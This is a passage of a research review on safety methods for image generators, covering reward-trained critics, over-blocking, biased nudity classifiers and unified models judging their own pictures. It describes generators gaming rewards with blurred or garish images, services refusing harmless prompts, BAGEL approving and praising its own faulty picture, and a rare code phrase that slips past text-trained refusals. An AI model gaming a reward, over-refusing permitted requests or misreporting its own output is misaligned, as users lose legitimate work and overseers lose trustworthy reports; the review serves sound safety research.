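Suppose a critic gives four battlefield paintings scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so the advantages $A_i$ are about 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. Training makes the steps that led to the first two paintings more probable and those that led to the other two less probable. The KL term penalises the squared difference between the new network's outputs and the original's, which discourages the generator from drifting too far.

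The reward in the main experiment came from the object detector behind GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 63% to 95%. The improvement carried over to objects left out of training (64% to 90%) and partly to larger numbers of objects. A model trained on up to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. So a critic's judgements can be trained into a generator, at least when the critic checks definite properties such as the number and colour of objects.

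### SafeDiffusion-R1

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of training to safety, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. (This is not the Kumar team that replaced a text layer in FLUX.) The reward comes from HPSv2, a model similar to CLIP that other researchers trained on people's preferences between pictures. The ordinary reward is the similarity between HPSv2's vectors for the picture and the prompt.

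If the prompt asks for nudity, that reward favours nudity. Kumar and colleagues therefore wrote five short phrases for safe pictures and three for unsafe ones, and took the direction $v$ from the average unsafe vector to the average safe one. If the prompt's vector $z_T$ points away from $v$, the program moves it towards safety before comparing it with the picture's vector $z_I$:

$$R=z_I\cdot\frac{z_T+\alpha v}{\|z_T+\alpha v\|},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

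Only the reward changes. The generator still receives the original prompt and gradually learns to answer it with a safer picture.

In a two-dimensional example with $v=(1,0)$ and an unsafe prompt at $(-0.6,0.8)$, the shifted target is about $(-0.12,0.99)$. A picture that follows the prompt exactly scores 0.87, down from 1 against the original prompt. A picture of the same scene without the harmful part, at $(0,1)$, scores 0.99, up from 0.8. A safe but irrelevant picture, at $(1,0)$, scores −0.12. The reward is therefore higher for a toned-down version of the request than for an exact match or an unrelated picture.

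The training prompts were about 1,900 requests for nudity and 7,100 harmless ones in the style of GenEval. The table shows NudeNet's detections on I2P and the percentage of I2P pictures that Q16 flagged.

| Method | Nudity detections | Flagged, all categories | Flagged, violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 646 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| UCE | 182 | 31.3 | 34.1 |
| ESD, other layers | 121 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
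| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe phrases only | 15 | 33.4 | 32.0 |

The paper's abstract reports 15 nudity detections and an 18% rate of inappropriate pictures, but these figures come from different versions of the model. The main version still does much better than UCE and ESD on both measures, though two other erasure methods, AdvUnlearn and SAeUron, left less nudity than it did, with 23 and 18 detections. In the same test, AlignGuard's version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had 425 detections, two thirds of them for feet, bellies and armpits. Training on 723 concepts evidently suppressed nudity less thoroughly than training aimed specifically at nudity.

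The evidence on quality is mixed. The GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, which is unusual for a safety method, but much of the gain probably comes from the GenEval-style training prompts, since the score was 44.1% with nudity prompts alone. FID worsened considerably, from 37 to 52, while UCE's stayed at 37 and ESD's rose to 41.

Kumar and colleagues reply that their model learned from synthetic pictures, which differ from the COCO photographs used to compute FID, and that FID does not measure visible quality. They are right about the second point, but their reply only explains how FID could rise without any damage and does not show that there was none. They support their reply with selected pictures, but a TIFA score would be better evidence.

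### Reward hacking

A generator trained on a score will raise it in whatever way is easiest, even if that makes the pictures worse, a problem known as reward hacking. Kumar and colleagues saw this when they tested a reward that only penalised similarity to the unsafe prompts. The average unsafe score dropped from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 91 to 167 because the model had learned to draw blurred, structureless pictures that resembled no prompt.

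In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoregressive generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with several common rewards. HPS, the family of preference scores that SafeDiffusion-R1 uses, led to garish colours. An object detector led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. Combining the two helped only partly. None of the rewards prevented malformed pictures, such as people with duplicated limbs.

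The researchers then assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one well-formed and one malformed picture. HPS scored the well-formed picture higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. SafeDiffusion-R1's reward would therefore hardly penalise a generator that removed a soldier's wound but gave him a third arm.

Flow-GRPO's main defence against reward hacking is the KL penalty. Without it, the model still reached 95% on GenEval, but an automatic quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 when the penalty was used. When the reward was a preference score, leaving out the penalty made the model draw nearly the same picture from every starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty slows training and that some prompts still lead to reward hacking. AlignGuard seems to have avoided a loss of variety on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the average visual difference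 between its pictures stayed at 0.71, but on the larger SDXL that difference fell from 0.62 to 0.59.

The other defence is to use a better reward. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the reward alongside the generator, using reference pictures. Hong and colleagues instead asked a VLM whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and used the probability of "no" as an extra reward. A program refined the wording of the question using about 200 example pictures. This reward scored the picture without artifacts higher in 80% of pairs. Adding it to HPS raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, though the pictures scored lower on a separate measure of attractiveness.

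That experiment is the closest match to Constitutional AI's second stage, since a model reads a written instruction, judges each picture, and the generator trains on the result. The instruction could also describe open wounds. Kumar and colleagues tried something similar for nudity, subtracting 5 points whenever the VLM LLaVA decided that a picture matched an unsafe description. The average unsafe score fell from 0.25 to 0.15, compared with 0.002 for the steered reward, and FID rose slightly. They blame the all-or-nothing penalty, which sometimes penalized borderline safe pictures and made training unstable. Using a probability instead, as Hong and colleagues did, might avoid that.

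### Errors inherited from the critic

A critic's mistake in a revision loop spoils one picture, but in training it affects every picture the generator makes afterwards. If the critic penalizes red sashes, the generator stops producing them, and no blocked request appears in the logs. If the critic fails to detect burns, pictures that show burns score as well as any others, and training may even make them more common.

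Such errors are also hard to see in the results when the judge resembles the reward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared one picture from the public Flow-GRPO model with the best of sixteen from the original model, as chosen by a VLM. People judged the Flow-GRPO pictures correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in another. In the first check, an object detector similar to the training reward measured a lead about twice as large. A VLM judge found no lead, because it tended to accept the same wrong pictures that the VLM picker had chosen. Neither AlignGuard nor SafeDiffusion-R1 was trained on the detectors later used to evaluate it, which counts in their favour. But only AlignGuard's results include a human check, and it was small.

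Bhatnagar also compares this kind of training with picking the best of sixteen pictures from the original model. The two worked about equally well on the four fifths of prompts that did not mention position, but training worked far better on prompts such as "a cup left of a dog". With 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the original had missed, and the original solved half of those when it had 1,024 attempts. So the training mostly made rare successes common. If the same holds for safety, a trained generator would rarely paint wounds but still could, and someone who asked often enough would probably get one. Training does save compute over time, since 1,000 GPU-hours of training use less than drawing sixteen pictures for every prompt after about 134,000 prompts.

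### Harms that were not in the training

*AlignGuard*'s supplement reports a test on 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts absent from CoProV2. The share of unsafe images fell from 41% to 6%. SafeDiffusion-R1 was trained without violent prompts, yet its violence rate fell from 46% to 17% and its illegal-activity rate from 40% to 26%.

The second result is less surprising given that the reward covered violence even though the prompts did not. One of the five phrases that define safety for SafeDiffusion-R1 describes an image with "no nudity, no gore, no weapons", and another asks for a non-violent one. The version without safe phrases left the violence rate at 32%, which fits this explanation. Phrases built on "no" are an odd choice for a relative of CLIP, which tends to ignore the word. The phrase about weapons would also count against the muskets in the battlefield painting. When Kumar and colleagues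 replaced the short phrases with many diverse ones, the GenEval score collapsed to 10.8%.

AlignGuard's experts seem to have had a similarly diffuse effect. If each of the seven had learned its own rule, it should have been the best in its own category, but only the hate and violence experts were. On sexual prompts, the hate expert reduced unsafe pictures to 11%, compared with 16% for the sexual expert. The self-harm expert tied for last on self-harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that categories share visual features, such as the blood in both violence and self-harm. Another possibility is that every expert learned much the same general preference for cheerful scenes from the "very positive" captions. That would reduce harm of all kinds, including kinds nobody had listed, but it would also remove the fallen soldiers from a picture of a battlefield.

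### A principle, or a habit of avoiding certain pictures?

A preference pair records which picture was preferred but not why. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and Findeis, 2026) makes this point about text, and it applies to images too. If the preferred painting has no wound and the rejected one does, the pair fits the rule "no open wounds", but it fits "no red patches on people" equally well. Nothing in the pair steers training towards the first rule if the second is easier to learn.

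Even for language models, written principles do not guarantee consistent results. Clifford and colleagues applied the same list of principles once with a language model as judge and once by majority vote, and the results agreed only 73% of the time. *C3AI* (2025) tested chatbots trained on a constitution against each principle separately and found that they followed some well and others poorly. A chatbot can at least take a principle as input again when it answers. The generators that AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 produce receive no policy as input, so they can follow only the principle fixed in training, if they follow one at all.

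An experiment could show whether a generator has learned the rule or just what violations usually look like. Researchers would have a critic judge a set of pictures under the battlefield policy, then train a generator on the judgements. They would leave out of the training both allowed pictures that look like violations, such as a soldier with a crimson sash or wine spilled on a tunic, and violations that look unlike the others, such as a severed limb in a black-and-white engraving. When prompted for these pictures, a generator that follows the rule should include the sash and leave out the severed limb. One that avoids pictures resembling those that scored badly should do the reverse.

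A second copy of the generator, trained on the same pictures under a policy that allows wounds but prohibits weapons, would guard against a misleading result. If both copies produce peaceful meadows, they have learned general caution, and the policy's wording made no difference. People would have to judge the pictures, because a critic that confuses sashes with wounds would give a perfect score to a generator that had learned the same mistake. Recording the critic's own answers on the held-out pictures would also show whether the generator's mistakes came from the critic or arose in training. Neither AlignGuard nor SafeDiffusion-R1 includes such a test. Their benchmarks count unsafe pictures from unsafe prompts, so a generator that avoids everything red can score as well as one that has learned the rule.

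## Can a written rule cover images whose meaning depends on context?

A good enough critic could learn to tell a crimson sash from an open wound, because they look different. But a policy may also treat two pictures that look the same differently, depending on who made them, for whom and why.

### Three pairs of pictures

An anatomy textbook and a pornographic drawing can show the same body parts in the same detail. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) quotes a dictionary definition of pornography that depends on what the maker intended the viewer to feel. Some labels in Hive's commercial image classifier treat diagrams, drawings and paintings the same way as photographs, according to its documentation, *Visual Moderation*, so it may not even matter that an image is a diagram.

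The same press photograph of a wounded soldier can inform a newspaper's readers or entertain visitors to a gore site. Song and colleagues include journalism among the settings for their policies, which makes sense for uploaded photographs but less sense for a generator, because a generated picture of a casualty doesn't record a real event. It could illustrate an article about a war, but anyone who presents it as a photograph is spreading a falsehood.

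A painting of a prime minister in prison clothes is satire on a magazine cover, but a realistic version posted without comment during an election could convince people that the prime minister had been arrested. Critic models already struggle with hateful memes, which should be easier to judge because the caption is part of the image. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that memes were the hardest of its image tests for every model, with no F1 score above 0.87, while its own models scored 1.0 on a violence test.

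At least four facts are not in the image itself: what the maker intends, whether the people shown have consented, who will see the picture, and whether the scene is real. A service can learn something about intent from the prompt and about the audience from the user's account. Checking consent or whether the scene is real usually requires outside evidence, such as a signed release or news reports. The pictures that Grok made of women in bikinis were harmful mainly because the women had not consented.

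### How much of the rule survives

Suppose the battlefield policy includes the rule "no open wounds, except in first-aid material". The table shows what happens to this rule in each form that safety methods use.

| Form | What the rule becomes | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept list | "Open wound" to erase, perhaps "first-aid diagram" to preserve | The link between the two, and the reason for the exception |
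| Steering direction | A push away from wounds, which the service can switch off for some customers | Any exception that depends on the individual request |
| Class label | "Gore" or "not gore" for each picture | The purpose of the picture |
| Reward | A higher score for pictures without wounds | The rule itself, which the generator never receives |
| Policy text for a reasoning model | The whole sentence | None of the wording, but the model may have to take the user's word about the purpose |

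In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured this problem for steering directions. They trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones, using only the vectors from a generator's text encoder. It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not seen before and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary ones. But it also flagged 27% of harmless terms from neighbouring subjects, such as combat sports, medical emergencies (which first-aid manuals cover) and historical conflicts (which battle paintings depict).

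Removing more directions doesn't solve this, because removing enough to cover the unsafe terms also distorts nearby harmless terms. The terms for a single category of harm spread over about 22 directions, and the terms for all seven categories spread over about 187.

Park and colleagues' remedy, CALM, compares each prompt with matched pairs of phrases, one unsafe and one harmless. If $x$ is the prompt's vector, $u$ the unsafe phrase's and $b$ the harmless one's, it computes

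$$m=\cos(x,u)-\cos(x,b).$$

If the similarities are 0.30 to "open wound" and 0.25 to "bandaged arm", $m$ is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. CALM then moves the words responsible for the positive score towards the harmless side. If no category of harm gets a positive score, it leaves the prompt unchanged. This is gentler than using a single direction for everything, but a prompt for a first-aid diagram of a wound would probably also get a positive score, and the wound would then be missing from the image.

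Better wording helps a critic that reads the policy, but it can also remove distinctions that depend on an image's purpose. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* recommends breaking vague terms such as "sexual content" into objective ones. An objective rule about visible body parts is easier to apply consistently, but it gives the same result for a textbook illustration and a pornographic drawing if both show the same body parts.

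Song and colleagues' medical policy permits nudity only in medical or educational contexts. However, the VLMs that prepared their data classified the context from the picture, so in practice the exception covers pictures that look medical. A reasoning model that also receives the prompt, as OpenAI's monitor does, has more evidence of the image's purpose, but anyone can add "for a first-aid manual" to a prompt even if it isn't true.

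### How often harmless requests fail

The main evidence on over-blocking by image services comes from *OVERT*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025). They used a language model to write harmless prompts that sound risky, such as one asking for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the game Minecraft. They also used it to write harmful counterparts. They then tested five systems on up to 1,800 harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, they counted a response as safe if the system refused or produced an acceptable picture. Results are given as percentages.

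| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts about violence refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 34.0 | 82.5 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro, strictest setting | 35.9 | 86.5 | 62.2 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 32.5 | 57.5 |
| DALL-E 3 through the programming interface | 18.5 | 15.0 | 67.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0 | 1.5 | 19.5 |

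Cheng and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.898) between safety and over-refusal, which they call a fundamental trade-off. Their table suggests that the trade-off is partly avoidable. Through the programming interface, DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro and handled more harmful ones safely. The researchers credit DALL-E 3's text filter, which is based on a language model.

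Some of the refusals seem to depend on keywords rather than meaning. A video-game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while a realistic scene of smugglers charting such routes in a warehouse was accepted. Rewording the harmless prompts about illegal activities reduced refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

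These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. The systems they tested are also old now.

Newer results are mixed. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) requested pictures of everyday scenes without stating attributes such as race or gender. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of these requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The requests that got no picture from Nano Banana 2 were mostly related to race, religion or profession. But GPT Image 2 can still over-block. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), it refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

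### Classifiers that flag women more often

Over-blocking also affects some people more than others. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three "not safe for work" classifiers on two image collections that they treat as free of such material. In the collection from the web, the worst classifier flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men. The web pictures of women may have been more revealing, but the same classifier also flagged 5.1% of women and 0.8% of men in COCO's everyday scenes. Maps of which parts of a picture had influenced the classifier centred on women's faces, in one case when a man wearing much less stood beside the woman.

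Stable Diffusion's safety checker, another of the three, had a smaller gap on the web pictures (5.5% for women and 4.1% for men) and almost none on COCO. It also flagged sausages and doughnuts. Its error rate was highest for pictures of children, at 9.1%, which may be partly because it uses a lower threshold for pictures that resemble children.

Riccio and colleagues found a similar pattern in art. NudeNet wrongly flagged 8.3% of female nudes and 5.5% of male nudes from WikiArt, an online collection. A second classifier had a similar gap, but a third flagged about 35% of each.

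Riccio and colleagues also tested the three classifiers on 143 artworks that social media platforms had censored. If all of these count as acceptable, the classifiers wrongly flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of them. After further training on art and pornography, all three still flagged about 40%, and the researchers conclude that visual information alone may not be enough. But they got better results with CLIP, which they used to compare each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn". CLIP passed 84.7% of the censored works, also without any context beyond the picture, so some of the errors must come from the classifiers and not from missing context. CLIP was also more lenient, catching 82.8% of the pornography compared with NudeNet's 95.8%.

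Bias in these classifiers affects safety research as well as users. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used such a detector to study how often generators sexualise women, but acknowledged that the detector may flag women more often. A generator could also improve its score on a biased detector just by drawing fewer women.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could generate pictures of people. It suspended that ability about three weeks later, after users complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024) and about apparent refusals to depict white people.

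In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

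Google was trying to fix a real problem that still exists. Dai and colleagues tested the open model Qwen-Image on scenes chosen because the model leaned towards a stereotype in them. When the prompt left the attribute open, the model drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%. The stereotype rate across all prompts would be lower. In the scenes with the strongest lean, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite.

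Google mistakenly applied a reasonable rule without its exceptions. Unlike consent, the context needed to recognize those exceptions was often in the prompt, since "Viking" refers to a time and place. A model that compared the rule with the prompt could have avoided many of these errors.

### Whose rule?

Even with all the relevant facts, a critic's verdict would depend on whose rule it applied. When Piao and colleagues tested five policies on the same pictures, the share that counted as unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the policy. Researchers don't agree on a standard either. *Automatic Synthesis of Safe Counterfactuals for Harmful Images* (Lee, 2025) describes a lack of consensus among the datasets used to train and test safety classifiers.

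One answer is to let the rule vary with the user. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that an artist exploring difficult themes, a researcher studying trauma and a parent protecting a child need different limits. Its method, PSA, gives the generator a description of the user along with the prompt.

The researchers invented 1,000 users with different ages, genders, religions and health conditions, and GPT-4.1-mini inferred which kinds of content each would ban or allow. Like AlignGuard, PSA trains with Diffusion-DPO on pictures made from unsafe prompts and their safe rewrites, but in PSA the preferred picture can depend on the user. For an unsafe prompt about violence, the safe picture is preferred if the user bans violence and the violent one if the user allows it, while for the safe rewrite the safe picture is always preferred.

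A language model turns each profile into 4,096 numbers, $e_u$. The original generator stays frozen, and a small added network feeds the profile into each cross-attention layer alongside the encoded prompt $c$:

$$\text{output}=A(c)+A'(e_u)$$

Here $A$ is the layer's original attention to the prompt and $A'$ is the new attention to the profile. This adds about 6% to generation time. The table shows the percentage of pictures that Q16 or NudeNet flagged on the paper's own prompts.

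| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 50.5 | 58.0 |
| AlignGuard | 43.0 | 46.5 |
| PSA, most permissive profile | 25.6 | 39.0 |
| PSA, strictest profile | 20.3 | 9.6 |

The user's profile makes a large difference on SDXL but much less on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where most of PSA's effect is general caution. On that model, PSA halves the share of unsafe images even for the most permissive user, a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content, and the strictest profile lowers it by only another five percentage points.

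A stricter test requires a picture to leave out what the user bans and still show what the user allows. On SDXL, PSA passed 68% of the time, while AlignGuard passed 57% using prompts that a language model had rewritten for each user. PSA passed 65% of the time for users who weren't in the training data. These results are promising, but GPT-4.1-mini both inferred the users' preferences and judged the pictures. Three human experts mostly agreed with its judgements on a sample, but no real users stated what they wanted.

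The case for a common standard is strongest when the person harmed is not the user. A profile describes the viewer, so it can help with pictures that would upset the viewer, but it can't be used to tell whether someone in the picture consented to appear or whether other people will mistake the scene for a real event. The PSA paper calls for a "Universal Safety Floor" that no user can switch off, covering material such as child sexual abuse images. It also recommends that users choose their own settings, because guessing them from religion or health would invite stereotyping.

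The two sides therefore agree that a fixed minimum should cover the worst content, but differ on how much else it should cover. In PSA's training data, a universal rule covers illegal activity, copyright infringement and political content, while hate and harassment are left to the user's preference. That seems wrong for harassment, since a humiliating picture usually targets someone other than the person who requested it.

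## Do models that both read and draw images know what they have drawn?

If a unified model, which can both read and draw images, could judge its own battlefield painting, the service would not need a separate critic. But this would take more than the ability to read images, and it is easy to confuse three abilities a model might have.

A model that both reads and draws images might be able to describe a picture before drawing it. For example, it might say that one soldier in a battlefield painting will have an open wound. It might also be able to find the wound in a finished painting that someone uploads. And it might be able to admit, without any complaint from the user, that a picture it has just made is wrong. A model can do one of these well and another badly, and safety methods rely on these abilities at different times.

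### Describing a picture before drawing it

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe the same posters in words. They graded each poster's drawing and description against the same list of requirements. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements on average, and the drawings failed about 6%. For the second Harry Potter film, the drawing was nearly perfect, but the description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, who are not on the poster.

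The grading exaggerates the gap a little. Whenever a description or drawing contained a major invention, such as an extra character, the researchers added an entry to the list saying that it should not be present. The inventions came from the descriptions, so the descriptions were bound to fail almost all of those entries. Without them, one grading run gives error rates of 35% for descriptions and 5% for drawings, still a sevenfold difference. The researchers also chose posters that ChatGPT-5 draws well, and kept the most accurate drawing when it offered several.

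OpenAI hasn't published how ChatGPT-5 makes pictures, which raises a more basic doubt. Its language model may pass the request to a separate image model, which would explain why one can't describe what the other has memorised. Aerni and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version on two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, training only the language model at the core of each. The models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names alone, with the right eyes, hair and accessories. When given the same names and multiple-choice questions about those features, they were only about a third as accurate as when drawing, barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

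In another experiment, the models learned made-up words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. They could draw combinations of words they had never seen together, so they had not just memorised pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner about 97% of the time, but it did worse than chance when asked which corner the position word meant.

The models may have had no practice at describing the pictures, because this training paired names with pictures and never with descriptions. Aerni and colleagues compare the effect to the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" often can't say that B is A. But web data is lopsided in the same way, since a page about a film is more likely to show the poster than to describe it in detail. Telling ChatGPT-5 to visualize the poster first did not help. The researchers suggest letting models actually draw as part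 of their reasoning. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) sets out to test that idea, and cites earlier evidence that knowledge carries over between drawing and answering questions more for some concepts than for others.

For the safety test, the researchers used feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They taught Janus-Pro to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a rare expression. They then trained it, in text only, to refuse requests for feet, including deliberately misspelled ones, while accepting requests for other things. The model refused 89% of requests with ordinary words for feet and 24% of those with the rare expression. When the researchers forced it to start an image, it still produced valid pictures of feet, so it had not forgotten how to draw them.

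The researchers planted the expression themselves, and the refusal rate for it varied a lot between their three training runs. So the experiment shows that such a gap can exist, but it doesn't measure how common the gap is in real products. The result resembles those on concept erasure, where a newly learned "word" often brought back a concept that the ordinary word no longer produced.

This is a bigger problem for checks made before drawing than for checks of the finished image. Before there is an image, a safety check has only words to work with. It can use the prompt, a plan requested from the model, or the model's own refusal. If the model's words don't reflect what it is about to draw, all of these can fail together. For example, someone might request the battlefield using a forum's code phrase for open wounds. The plan might then mention only soldiers resting in a field, while the painting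 would still show the wounds.

A check of the finished image takes the pixels as input, so it doesn't depend on which phrase produced them or whether the model could have described the result in advance. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the image check caught more unsafe pictures than the prompt check, which is at least consistent with this.

### Reading the finished picture

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that multimodal language models gave generated pictures overall ratings comparable to people's, but differed greatly from people on particular qualities. The models were good at judging whether a picture had the right composition but much worse than people at spotting incorrect anatomy. An open wound is a small detail on a body, so a critic's ability to count soldiers and horses may not be good evidence that it will notice one.

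A unified model also has to read pictures it has drawn. In *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems*, Zhang (2026) had models describe a picture, draw a new one from that description and then answer questions using the new picture. Even strong models often struggled. Because errors could arise at any of the three steps, the test measures how well a model performs the whole sequence, not just how well it reads its own pictures.

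Agreement between a model's drawing and its reading doesn't prove much either, because both can contain the same error. *Unison* (2026), a benchmark for unified models, describes a model that miscounts five people in a picture as six and then draws six. The benchmark scores such cases as zero. A safety check could fail in a similar way if a model confuses open wounds with torn red cloth. When a user asks for a torn red tunic, the model might draw a wound and then describe the image as a torn red tunic. A separate critic with different training would have a better chance of catching the error.

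### Admitting that the picture is wrong

*AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot study on BAGEL, an open unified model. One prompt asked for a hand holding scissors, with both casting a shadow on a wall, and BAGEL drew the shadow incorrectly. When the researchers asked BAGEL to verify whether the picture matched the request, it approved the picture and praised its "adherence to physical rules". When they told it that the picture contained mistakes and asked for a diagnosis, it correctly pointed to the shadow's position and shape.

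Huang and colleagues report that BAGEL often approves faulty pictures in this way. The model does seem to contain information about whether an image is correct, since Fan and colleagues found that a simple readout of its internal activity separates correct images from incorrect ones fairly well.

The pilot study is weak evidence, though. It shows one example and doesn't report error rates or what BAGEL does when told that a *good* picture contains mistakes. If BAGEL finds fault with good pictures too, it may be agreeing with whatever the question implies. An odd shadow is also a fairly safe guess for a picture of scissors in sunlight.

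Even so, the result matters for any safety check that begins with an open question, such as "Does this picture break the policy?" If the model tends to answer that the picture is fine, the loop will usually end before the model has to look for the wound, however good it is at finding one.

Bai and colleagues' method for chatbots doesn't have this problem, because its instruction presumes a fault and the model only has to explain *how* the response was harmful. An overstated critique does little harm in text, since a revision can leave a good answer almost unchanged, but correcting an imaginary fault in a picture means repainting part of it.

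Suppose 10 of 100 battlefield paintings contain an open wound. If the model approves seven of those when asked the open question, those seven reach users. If the program instead tells the model every time that there is a wound, the model may find all ten. But it may also wrongly report wounds in many of the other 90 paintings, and the editor will then start removing sashes and red flags.

A specific question that doesn't presuppose the answer may work better. In the other half of their pilot study, Huang and colleagues used two pictures made for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", only one of which got the arrangement right. When they asked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL for an overall score, it gave both pictures 0.848. They then asked, "Does the tree partially hide the bench?", and the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.592 for the wrong picture and 0.914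 for the right one.

The specific question separated the two pictures, but 0.592 is still more than half, so a program that took the likelier answer would have passed both. The probabilities are more useful for ranking pictures, or with a threshold tuned on examples. Huang and colleagues use them for ranking. During training, a language model splits each request into specific questions, and a separate model's answers supply the reward.

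For the battlefield policy, the first question would be "Does any soldier have an open wound?", the next would be about severed limbs, and so on through the rules. CLUE, the image critic with a written constitution, already works rule by rule. But a list of specific questions misses any fault that nobody thought to ask about.

### Safer in words than in pictures

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety training covers text and images equally in models that handle both, using 6,802 cases across seven tasks. Four produce pictures: drawing from a prompt, editing a picture, combining two pictures, and drawing and then editing over four turns. The other three produce text in response to a written request, a picture of a written request, or a picture with a question about it.

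In many of the cases, the inputs are dangerous only when combined. In one, the model receives a picture of someone bathing a puppy with pet shampoo, a picture of a bleach bottle, and an instruction to replace the shampoo with the object in the second picture.

The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and a dozen open systems. Three models acted as judges, and their average severity ratings correlated closely with people's ($r=0.96$) when grouped by model and task. The table shows the percentage of unsafe outputs for some systems. A dash means the researchers didn't test the system on that task.

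| System | Draw | Edit | Combine | Four turns | Written request | Request in a picture | Picture and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | – | – | – | 50.3 | 22.6 | 36.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
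| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 |

GPT-5 has the clearest gap, with an unsafe rate that averages about 30% over the four picture tasks and 8% over the three text tasks. The paper gives 33% for the picture tasks, which doesn't match its own table. In most of GPT-5's refusals on text tasks, the model itself declined in words. In the picture tasks, every refusal from GPT-5 and Gemini was a block by the surrounding system, which suggests that safety in these tasks depended mostly on filters.

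Some of the gap between the picture and text tasks may come from the choice of cases. The four picture tasks share one set of unsafe targets and the three text tasks share another, and the two sets cover partly different categories of harm. "Gemini 2.5" is two models, one for pictures and one for text, so its gap is not evidence of what a single network can recognize. Nexus-GEN shows the opposite pattern, with lower average rates for pictures than for text.

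Lee and colleagues suspect that open models look safer on the complicated picture tasks because they often fail to follow the instructions. If so, this is the same effect that made garbled pictures count as safe in Leng and colleagues' tests, and the rates of unsafe output on tasks that combine pictures could rise as open models improve.

The benchmark also asks each model whether its own output was unsafe and compares the answer with the outside judges' verdict. The "self-awareness score" is the share of cases in which they agree:

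$$\mathrm{SAS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[R_j=S_j]$$

Here $R_j$ is 1 if an outside judge considers output $j$ unsafe, $S_j$ is 1 if the model itself does, and the bracket is 1 when the two match. Most models scored around 60%.

A model can score 60% at judging whether its own outputs are safe without any self-knowledge. Suppose 60 of its 100 outputs are unsafe. If it answers "unsafe" every time, it scores 60%. It also scores 60% if it correctly flags 40 of the 60 unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 20 of the 40 safe ones. The score counts missed violations and false alarms equally, so it doesn't reveal whether a model is too lenient with its own outputs.

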